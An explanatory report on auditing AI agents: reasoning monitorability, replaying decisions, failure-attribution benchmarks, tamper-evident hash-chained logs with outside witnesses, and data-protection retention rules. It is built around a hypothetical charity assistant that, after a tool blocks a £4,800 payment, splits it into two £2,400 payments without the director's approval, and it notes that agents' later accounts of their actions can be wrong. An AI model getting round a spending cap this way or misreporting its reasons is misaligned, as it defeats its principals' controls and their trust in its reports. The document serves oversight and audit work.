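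These findings matter most to an auditor when something is missing from the reasoning. If the assistant's reasoning mentions the £5,000 line, that is some evidence that the line influenced it, but leaving the line out is now only weak evidence that it had no influence. Deciding to split an invoice is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a model might do it without writing anything down. Skill at unwritten maths may not carry over to payments, but an auditor can't assume that it doesn't.

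Training might reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning Bakker and Anwar had deliberately made less informative. But reasoning can predict an action without identifying its cause. "I'll pay this in two parts" predicts the split but doesn't explain why the assistant failed to ask the director.

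### Reasons asked for afterwards

Reasoning written at 10:20 was in the context window when the model requested the payment at 10:21, so it could have influenced the request, unlike an answer the director gets on day 42. By then the context is also different, and the wording of her question may influence the answer. "Why did you ignore my limit?" implies that the assistant knew the limit, which is one of the things she is trying to find out. The agent's account of its past can also be wrong, as the studies of work reports found.

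Follow-up questions can still help. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that asking models follow-up questions and giving the resulting reasoning to a monitor improved the monitor's ability to detect certain properties of the models' behaviour. This doesn't establish that the answers identify the real causes of that behaviour.

The charity could ask such questions in a copy of the session, restored from the saved context and running the same model version. "What information did you rely on for this payment?" is a better question than one that mentions the director's limit. The harness should save the answer as a separate entry with its own date and the exact question, so nobody later mistakes it for reasoning from before the payment.

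If the model's later explanation of why it acted conflicts with its earlier reasoning, the earlier reasoning deserves more weight. Agreement between the two adds little evidence, because the model may have read that reasoning before explaining itself. An explanation is most useful when it names something the investigator can check, such as a file that nobody had thought to open.

### Rerunning the decision with one input changed

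Reading many transcripts doesn't establish what influenced an agent either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived through responses from outside services. This figure mostly reflects how the collection was built, since 84.6% of the classified test cases used that channel, so it is weak evidence that such responses are unusually dangerous.

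They argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should test the claim by running the agent again, or use a method that such tests have validated. The rerun of day 39 suggested earlier, with either the £5,000 line or the director's £2,000 rule in the approvals file, would be such a test. The charity would need a restored copy of the assistant and its files, along with simulated versions of the inbox and bank. Before changing the line, the charity should run the copy unchanged to check that it behaves like the original.

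If p₁ is the share of runs that split the invoice with the £5,000 line, and p₀ the share that do so with the director's rule, the estimated effect of the change is

Δ = p₁ − p₀.

Suppose the assistant splits the invoice in 31 of 40 runs with the £5,000 line and in 6 of 40 with the £2,000 rule. Then Δ = 0.775 − 0.150 = 0.625, or 62.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 45 to 80 points. That would be good evidence that the wrong line makes a split more likely, though the assistant sometimes splits the invoice without it.

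The starting point affects what the test measures. If the charity restores the assistant to its state at 10:20, the tool has already rejected £4,800, and the test measures how the line affects the assistant's response to that rejection. If the charity restores it to its state at the start of the day, an assistant with the right rule might ask the director and never attempt the £4,800 payment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish between the direct effect of what an agent reads and the total effect of an earlier event. An investigator should report which one the test measured.

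The charity could also keep the wording about £5,000 but attribute it to the supplier, which would test whether the missing source mattered. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, in an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moved identical wrong claims from a model's own thoughts to messages from users, tools or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Another option is for the charity to replace the line with irrelevant text of the same length, in case shortening the context itself changes the result.

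Because of randomness, a restored copy may differ from the original even when their saved files match exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in a simulated task whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies diverged from the live run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20%.

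The snapshots had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 restored copies matched the live run. Comparing the copies with one another wouldn't have revealed the fault, because they always agreed. Checking only the final outcome would have missed it too, because the outcome was the same in every condition. The test involved no model, and it remains unclear how much such differences would affect a model's behaviour.

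A model hosted by another company can give different outputs for the same input and settings, so exact replay may be impossible. The charity would then have to compare how often each result occurs over many runs, as in the example above. If the provider has retired model version 5.1, the charity can test only a successor, and the result may be weak evidence about the assistant that made the payments. A charity that expects a dispute should therefore run the test within days.

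### Can readers find the decisive step?

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of compute, so investigators usually start by reading the run and choosing a likely point of failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target for a failed run H = (h₁, …, hₙ) as the earliest step e whose error causes the failure. A method reads H and predicts a step ê. Step accuracy is P(ê = e), the probability of naming the right step. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because the method only has to name the right agent.

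*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark with failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. As *DeFA* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has 184 annotated runs, some from automatically generated systems and some from systems built by hand. *FALAT* (2026), a method that follows the dependencies between steps, achieved these scores:

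| Method and measure | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Sonnet 4), exact step | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, exact step | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| FALAT, responsible agent | 68.0% | 73.0% |

Even the better method named the wrong step in more than half of the runs, though its wrong answers were typically close to the right one. Newer versions of the models tested may do better. Knowing the correct answer to the original task doesn't reliably help. In *AgenTracer* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet scored 46.03% on a set of maths tasks when it had that answer and 50.79% when it didn't.

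TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, uses human-annotated traces. Wang and colleagues describe its task as locating failures in particular steps, components or interactions, which is broader than naming one decisive step.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 170 failed agent runs in 11 settings, including shop customer service and cloud service incidents. The task is to find the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. A run often contains many failures. For example, the 44 runs from one general-purpose system contained 295.

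The method generates rules from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run itself. It then tests each step against the rules that apply and logs every violation with its evidence. In one example, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, and the software recounted them from the tool's response. A model then reads the violations and picks the decisive step. The method located that step 75% more accurately on average than earlier work. This is a relative gain, so an improvement from 20% to 35% would count as 75%.

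The violation log may be more useful to an auditor than the model's final choice. For the charity, a rule could require the director's approval before any payment request above £2,000. The rule would flag the £4,800 payment attempted at 10:19, and a person could check the finding in a minute.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) had three human annotators independently label 30 of its 170 runs. Their agreement averaged 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotation took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 62.5 hours for all 170. The paper calls manual tracing prohibitively expensive and notes that labels for individual steps are often ambiguous.

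High agreement doesn't show that the annotators were right. They shared definitions and a checklist, and their labels became the benchmark's correct answers, so nobody checked those labels against independently established causes. Most of the runs were also short compared with six weeks of invoices, with a median of 36 steps in the longest group.

The answer also depends on the definition. In one run, Barke and colleagues found that the agents had recovered from the error marked as decisive in Who&When, and failed for good only after a later error. The charity's case has at least three candidates. The day 12 summary dropped the director's rule, the day 20 write replaced it in memory, and the first payment on day 39 moved money that the assistant couldn't get back. The day 20 write is the most useful for preventing a repeat, while the bank will care about the payment. An investigator should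 report all three and the links between them.

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by causing the failures themselves. Who&When Pro is a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Researchers therefore know from the experiment what caused each failure. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the benchmark doesn't report how closely its replays matched the original runs.

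At these levels of accuracy, the step a model picks as decisive is a good place to start reading, but the charity shouldn't report it as a finding.

### LEDGER's layers

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, start from the agent's final claim and help a reader work back to the evidence. Their software runs alongside an unmodified agent, records the session and builds a graph in layers. The prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the charity's assistant could have the same layers:

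| Layer | Example from the charity | How the software makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Records: messages, tool calls, results and file references | The request to pay £2,400, and the tool's reply | Ordinary code copies and indexes the session |
| Evidence Nodes: related records grouped into one piece of work, or an object such as a file | "Paid half of NV-212" | A model interprets the records |
| Workflow Nodes: phases of the task | "Paid the day's invoices" | A model interprets the records |
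| Typed links between these items | The approvals file "supports" the claim that the payments followed the rules | A model interprets the records |

Only the Trace Records are captured evidence. Hooks save an event when a session starts, when the user sends a message, before and after each tool call, when the agent asks for permission, and when a turn ends. Because hooks can miss some tool calls, the software also copies the full transcript unchanged and treats it as authoritative. If the software can't interpret a line, it records that fact so that the line doesn't silently disappear. The transcript only sometimes contains summaries of the model's reasoning, so a reader may not have the reasoning itself.

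Above that layer, a second model groups related records into Evidence Nodes. An Evidence Node might combine a command with its output, or represent a table that the agent produced. Workflow Nodes group the Evidence Nodes into six kinds of phase: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate and claim.

The links also come in six types. "Frames" connects a requirement or plan to the work it governs. "Uses" and "produces" connect work to files and other objects, "informs" connects a result to a later step, "checked by" points to a test, and "supports" connects evidence to the claim it backs. A reader can click on a final claim, follow its "supports" links and open the original records.

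Even the links that look factual are interpretations. Wang and colleagues expect a harness to log directly which items each step used and produced, but LEDGER's model infers much of this from the text of commands and their output. A "supports" link needs even more caution. If the model drew one from the approvals file to the claim that the charity's payments followed the rules, it would repeat the assistant's mistake and make it look like an independent finding.

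The evidence for LEDGER consists of two case studies, both run with GPT-5.5. In one, an agent cleaned air-quality measurements and described the daily pattern of pollution. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked this failure to the repairs, the successful rerun, and the tables and plot behind the final report.

The other example better shows what a final report can leave out. An agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard, and wrote another test. The final status showed one passing run, but the graph recorded which test covered which behaviour.

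Kim and colleagues reviewed these sessions themselves and did not measure whether other people found errors faster or more often with the graph. This needs testing because, in the user studies described earlier, a better interface raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Kim and colleagues warn that the graph can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and call it an aid to review rather than a source of truth. They also have not measured whether the software would build the same graph twice from the same session.

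### Summaries that link back to their sources

The director probably won't read the trace or a graph of it. She will read a summary, perhaps one that a model wrote. These rules would make it easier for her to check:

1. Link every factual statement to the exact log entry, file version or message behind it. A link to the whole session isn't enough.
2. State whether each sentence is about what happened, what influenced the action, or what justified it.
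3. Give the basis for each statement: the harness's log, an experiment, a person's or model's judgement, or the agent's own words. Name any model that made a judgement.
4. Quote rules and approvals word for word, with the person who gave them and the date.
5. Include failed attempts, conflicting evidence and questions that nobody has answered.
6. Have ordinary code check that every link opens and every quotation matches. A person should then open the sources for any statement that assigns blame.

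The sixth rule is needed because a working link can lead to a record that doesn't support the sentence. For day 39, using the invented results from the replay example, the summary might be a table:

| Statement | Kind of claim | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment tool blocked a £4,800 payment at 10:19 | Happened | E-3902 | Harness log |
| The assistant then made two payments of £2,400 | Happened | E-3906, E-3908, bank statement | Harness and bank records |
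| The £5,000 line made a split more likely | Influence | 80 replayed runs | Experiment with model version 5.1 |
| Nobody with authority had approved the payments | Justification | Day 1 permission record, approval fields | Harness log and the investigator's judgement |
| The assistant split the bill to get round the cap | Influence, not established | Reasoning saved before E-3906 | The model's own words |

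The last row belongs in the summary even though nobody has established the motive it describes. Most readers will suspect that motive as soon as they see the times and amounts, and the row shows them how little evidence there is for it. The charity could test it by rerunning day 39 repeatedly with the cap raised to £5,000. If the assistant then paid the full £4,800 in one payment in nearly every run, the cap probably led it to split the bill.

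## How can a reader tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

The director's case depends heavily on entry E-3902, which shows that the payment tool blocked a £4,800 payment before the assistant split the bill. The charity's log is an ordinary database table, so anyone with an administrator's password could delete that entry and renumber the rest. The supplier that runs the harness might want to delete it, since it makes the supplier's product look bad. A database crash could also lose an entry.

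### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on a four-level scale.

| Level | Protection | What the charity would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone with access can change entries without detection | Its present database table |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together | Storage that accepts only new entries |
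| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before, so a change breaks the later links | A hash in every entry |
| 3: signed | Entries or batches carry a digital signature that outsiders can check | A signing key as well |

Only two of the existing approaches they compared had any tamper-evident protection, which lets a reader detect a change but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

The charity should use both a hash chain and append-only storage, because a higher level doesn't fully replace a lower one. A hash chain in an ordinary file can reveal that someone changed an entry, but it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the file. Append-only storage prevents ordinary deletions, but its administrator may be able to switch the restriction off.

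Signing should also start early. If the charity first signed its log on day 42, the signature could show that nobody had changed the log since then, but not whether someone had deleted E-3902 on day 40.

### How a hash chain exposes a deletion

The hashes mentioned earlier come from a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length string (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

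In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. For entry eᵢ,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The software must write every entry in one strict format, because otherwise a harmless change in the order of the fields would also change the hash.

Part of the charity's log might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

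| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-3901 | Assistant opened invoice NV-212 | 5c0e | a41f |
| E-3902 | Payment tool blocked £4,800 | a41f | 92d7 |
| E-3903 | Harness returned the error to the assistant | 92d7 | 1b6c |

Suppose someone deletes E-3902. A checking program recomputes the hashes in order and finds that E-3903 records the previous entry's hash as 92d7, but the entry now before it has the hash a41f. The program reports a break there, so the director knows where to start asking questions. The program can't restore the missing entry.

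To hide the break, the culprit could write a41f into E-3903. That changes E-3903's own hash, so E-3904 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The culprit therefore has to recompute every later hash. The software in *AuditWeave* (2026) records about 44,600 chained events per second on one processor core, so a similar program could rebuild the charity's few thousand entries in a fraction of a second.

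### What a valid chain can miss

A chain can pass every check even when entries are missing from its end, because no remaining entry depends on them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test in which events were edited and deleted at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The chain alone was enough to detect the changes at every position except the last event.

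Accidents can also remove entries from a log without being detected. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) repeatedly crashed a database that confirmed new entries before they were safely on disk. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed its checks.

Whoever controls the whole log can also rebuild it, or keep two versions, each valid on its own, and show one to the director and the other to the bank. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a copy of the log's hashes held elsewhere always revealed that there were two versions, but no protection stored with the log did.

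A chain can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder, such as a payment through the bank's website, because its absence breaks no link.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

A recorder makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the charity's recorder signs every entry, an intruder who gets into the database but doesn't have the private key can't forge the signatures needed to rebuild the chain.

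But the supplier probably holds that key. It could delete E-3902, rebuild the chain and sign everything again. Nian and colleagues say outsiders can verify signed records without relying on the original system, but that is true only if the operator can't sign a replacement. They put signed records at the top level of their scale whether or not the operator can do this, although the difference is crucial in a dispute with the operator.

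The usual remedy is a witness outside the operator's control who keeps a small piece of evidence about the log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash-chained file. Anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. A witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash.

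The charity's accountant could be the witness. Every hour, the harness might send the accountant a message such as "Day 39, 11:00. 3,912 entries. Latest hash 6e2a." If the supplier later removed E-3902 and rebuilt the chain, the log would no longer have that hash at entry 3,912. If someone deleted entries from the end, the count would be too low. The accountant doesn't need to see any of the payments.

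The witness protects only what the harness has already reported. Between 10:21 and 11:00 on day 39, someone could still have erased the payments from the log without contradicting the accountant's copy. More frequent messages shorten that period.

Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, plans to fund it by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in the argument for witnesses, but the argument is sound. He says most adopters of halo-record so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

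Timestamping authorities and transparency logs are more formal witnesses than an accountant. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time, and Sharif's draft recommends this for agents with strongly verified identities. A transparency log is a public, append-only list that a known organisation runs. Either can settle a dispute only if the parties agreed in advance to trust it. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead put their hashes on a public blockchain, which doesn't require that agreement. They acknowledge that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. A charity that already trusts its accountant has little reason to use a blockchain.

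### Proving one entry with about 20 hashes

Proving that a single entry belongs to the log is awkward with a plain chain. If the bank wanted evidence that the £2,400 payment is there, it would have to work through every later entry to connect the payment to the accountant's latest hash.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. Take a log of eight entries. The software hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two, and then one, called the root. The root depends on all eight entries. To prove that entry 5 is present, the operator supplies that entry and three hashes, and the reader

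1. hashes entry 5 and combines the result with the hash of entry 6
2. combines that result with the hash covering entries 7 and 8
3. combines that result with the hash covering entries 1 to 4, and compares the outcome with the witness's root

If the two roots match, entry 5 was in the log when the witness received the root. The reader hasn't seen any other entry.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with d levels of pairing covers 2ᵈ entries, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the general rule that proof length grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

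*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a version of this tree for logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype's proof was 3 KB, while a classic hash chain might need 800 MB.

Their design assumes that the log's operator may be dishonest. The operator must publish a signed root after each new event, and auditors can demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular event is in the log. An incremental proof shows that a newer root covers the same past events as an older one, so auditors would detect a rollback or a fork.

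These proofs work only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach write, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." They also assume that at least one auditor is honest. The charity's accountant should therefore run a check every month as well as filing the hourly messages.

### Events that never reach the log

Hashes protect only the entries that the recorder receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. A designer can also leave events out on purpose. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a signed, hash-chained log of every action the system allows. A log restricted to allowed actions would omit the £4,800 rejection, however well protected the log was.

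The charity can look for missing events by matching attempts to outcomes and comparing the log with bank statements. It can also reduce the number of events lost in crashes by choosing when the recorder writes.

Shaw studied this in Oathpost, a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Oathpost saves each decision to disk before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it doesn't give one. The client software then refuses the call if the organisation has chosen the "closed" setting. With the "open" setting, the call runs and the client saves a gap marker, which records that a call ran without a decision.

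A charity would probably want the closed setting for payments and the open one for reading invoices. Oathpost defaults to open, so the charity would have to change the setting for payments.

Shaw tested the design with 13 kinds of fault, including crashed databases, broken network connections and full storage. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had exactly one record. Shaw checked this against the clients' own notes, because the chain couldn't have revealed records missing from its end. The tests ran on one laptop, assumed an honest operator and didn't include power cuts.

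The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the two-second limit. An entry that allows a payment therefore doesn't prove that the payment happened.

### Who may write to the log

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares agent logs with aircraft flight recorders. The manufacturer seals the recorder and an independent investigator opens it, so the airline controls neither step. A log written by the operator's own software is more like a logbook kept by the crew. The paper proposes pairing the software's log with a report from separate security hardware, which can confirm the identity of the platform writing the log.

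The charity can separate duties without special hardware.

| Who | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Request actions and read past entries | Add, change or delete entries |
| Harness | Add entries | Change or delete entries |
| Supplier's administrators | Maintain the storage | Sign entries or control the accountant's copy |
| Accountant | Keep the counts and hashes, and run checks | Add or change entries |

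The assistant must not have indirect access to the log, for example through a shell command that runs with the harness's permissions. The supplier's administrators are harder to restrict because someone has to maintain the storage. They may still be able to alter or destroy the log, but they can't do so undetected once the accountant has the hashes.

If the supplier destroys the log, the hashes prove only that it existed. The charity also needs a copy of the entries, stored where the supplier can't delete it.

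Even when duties are separated, an intruder who takes over the harness can write false entries and link them correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues claim protection only for entries made before such a takeover.

### Is all this too expensive?

Nian and colleagues consider the objection that auditability adds too much overhead, and answer it mainly with figures from Aegis, their program for checking and logging tool calls. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Those delays include the policy check and are short compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

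Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), but those results concern its blocking, not its log. The same team built and tested Aegis, and it acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen its case.

Other developers report similar or smaller delays for their own systems. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), signing took about 102 microseconds (millionths of a second) and extending a hash chain took under 15. Nguyen and Husain's checks added about 174 microseconds per request. The system in *Proof of Execution* (2026) added about 2.7 milliseconds, including the time it took to make a policy decision. The Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging.

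Real deployments may be slower than these tests. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), writing one chained audit record took 39 to 56 microseconds in an in-memory test, but 6.3 and 8.9 milliseconds in two other environments. Even the longer delays would hardly be noticeable in the charity's work.

The extra work matters more for a busy service. In Shaw's tests, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. Each customer organisation's entries had to queue for a single chain. One organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second while keeping 99% of answers within half a second. That could limit a company running thousands of agents, but not the charity, whose log grows by about 100 entries a day.

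The record also needs little storage, apart from the saved context windows. An event took 512 bytes in the Agent Flight Recorder and 272 in a plain log. Only 36 of the extra 240 bytes came from the chain and the tree, and most of the rest came from fuller records of things like approvals and effects. Those fields made the log easier to search. In one test, a keyword search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant one.

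At 512 bytes each, the charity's entries would take up about 19 MB a year. A context window of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kB of text, so saving 100 complete windows a day would take up about 15 GB a year. The total would be much smaller if the harness stored each message only once.

A public witness needn't cost much either. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that, with one hash for every 100 events, protecting 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices, so actual fees could differ.

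For an organisation like the charity, the computing costs are therefore too small to support the objection. Staff time, which the measurements above don't include, is a more serious expense, because someone has to look after the keys, run the checks and investigate any breaks.

### When the logs are missing

An investigator may still have to work with an incomplete record. Zorz quotes Kuan on a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, the company reported that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

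If several agents wrote a document together and only the text survives, the method mentioned earlier that hides statistical signals in the text, called implicit execution tracing, may show who wrote which part. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that slightly changes which tokens it tends to choose. An auditor who has the keys can then look for each agent's pattern. At position t, agent a gets the score

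f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a),

where the sum runs over the w tokens starting at t, and xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits the agent's pattern. The agent with the highest score probably wrote that stretch, and a lasting change of leader suggests that another agent took over.

With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. With all identifiers removed from the Who&When failure logs, the method found the right agent in under a quarter of cases and the exact step in about 4% to 15%. With the identifiers intact, the same procedures found the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases, so part of the difficulty is in diagnosing the failure itself.

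An auditor can use a lead that is wrong three times out of four to decide where to look, but not to justify blaming anyone. The method also works only if every agent used its key while writing and the auditor has the list of keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge it.

The charity has only one assistant, so this method would not help. The director would have to rebuild day 39 from the bank statement, the supplier's emails and any old backups. She could use the accountant's hashes to check the backups. If someone found a copy of the log from that afternoon, she could recompute its chain through entry 3,912. If the result matched the hash the accountant received at 11:00, she could rely on the copy up to that entry being the same log the harness had reported that morning, regardless of who had kept it since.

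## What must be kept, what must be deleted, and who may read it?

The harness saved the assistant's whole context window before the first £2,400 payment, and that copy holds more than the director needs. It includes the memory file on Northside Van Hire, which the assistant had just opened. Suppose the file records that Northside's bookkeeper sent the day 20 email about the £5,000 limit, gives her mobile number, and notes that she will be away for an operation. She mentioned the operation once, to explain a late invoice. The charity now has it on record in an email, a memory file, a search index and every saved context window in which the assistant opened that file.

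A full record of what an agent knew is therefore also a record of the people it dealt with. The director needs it to explain the payments, and the bookkeeper has good reason to want her details removed.

### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. The charity uses pounds, so assume it is British and follows the UK's version, which is similar on these points. Three of the rules matter most for logs:

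- **Data minimisation.** An organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.
- **Storage limitation.** It may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires.
- **Erasure.** A person can ask the organisation to delete their data, for example because it no longer needs the data or never had a lawful reason to hold it. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

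The possibility that an investigator might want a record one day is too vague to count as a purpose for keeping it. The charity can easily justify keeping the payee, amount and approval for each payment, but not a record of the bookkeeper's operation.

The right to erasure has exceptions, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The two relevant here let an organisation keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Both depend on necessity, so if the charity needs one sentence of an email for a claim, the exception doesn't automatically cover the rest.

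### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that safety law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. Annex III covers eight sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists all eight.

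The duties are in *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) and *Article 26* (European Commission).

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the organisation that develops the system) | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
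| 26 | Deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these three duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Pages that list the earlier dates of August 2026 or August 2027 are out of date.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard appeared that month and covers quality management, so companies still have no harmonised standard for what a log should contain.

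Systems already in use before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption may be hard to rely on for an agent whose model, tools and prompts change every few months. An organisation claiming it will need dated configuration records to show what changed.

The Act wouldn't normally cover a British charity. It would cover an Irish charity with the same assistant, but the logging duties probably wouldn't apply because paying invoices isn't one of the eight areas. They could apply if the assistant began ranking job applicants. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system used in a listed area can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and performs, for example, a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles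 people.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs only of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, not a full transcript. The six-month minimum for keeping those logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. An organisation that saves every context window therefore can't rely on the AI Act alone to justify this. It needs a purpose of its own that would satisfy the GDPR.

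### Brokers and hospitals

Some industries have had stricter record-keeping rules for decades. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokerage firms to keep business communications for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. Firms can store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and can recreate the original.

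That rule would cover an agent's email to a client as clearly as it would an employee's. It is less clear whether it covers the prompts and drafts behind the email. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) describes this uncertainty as a familiar regulatory problem that AI has raised again.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, added a chapter on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which the law firm Debevoise summarises in *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The chapter describes monitoring that includes logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check for errors. It also lists auditability as a risk of AI agents, along with actions that exceed what the user authorised. The guidance creates no new legal duty, but a firm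 that followed it would have most of the "known" part of the charity's payment entry. According to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), FINRA's 2027 report covers agents again.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires health organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. If an agent reads a patient's file to book an appointment, the log should show which agent opened the file, when, and for whom. The rule doesn't require the log to repeat the file's contents, and a log that included them would be another patient record to protect.

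An agent's memory can create such a record without anyone intending it. HIPAA requires a contract, called a business associate agreement, before a supplier handles patient data. OpenAI says its agreement doesn't cover ChatGPT's improved memory, which synthesises past chats, and tells customers not to enter patient information when using that feature. It is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, but an administrator can turn it on. If a hospital did so without warning its staff, patient details might end up in a store that the agreement doesn't cover.

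### Deleting from a log that nobody may alter

Blanking the bookkeeper's phone number in a hash-chained log would break the chain, just as tampering would, so the charity has to plan for deletion before it writes the first entry. Designers have three main ways to do this.

**Redaction that leaves a marker.** The software removes the text but keeps the entry and marks it as redacted. Anthropic's redaction of memory versions, described earlier, works this way.

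In a chain, this works only if the chain covers a fingerprint of the personal text and never the text itself. Let fᵢ be the ordinary fields of entry i, pᵢ the personal text, and rᵢ a long random number stored beside it, known as a salt. The harness computes

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ pᵢ) and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ fᵢ ‖ cᵢ).

To delete the personal text, the charity destroys pᵢ and rᵢ but keeps cᵢ. The hash hᵢ doesn't change, so the chain still passes its check. The charity then adds an entry recording who deleted the text, on what date and why.

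The salt prevents the guessing described earlier for hashed payment requests. A British mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, so without a salt, a program that computes ten million hashes a second could try every possible number in 100 seconds. Dates of birth are even easier to guess, because a century has only about 36,500 of them. Once the charity has destroyed every copy of the salt, nobody can test a guess.

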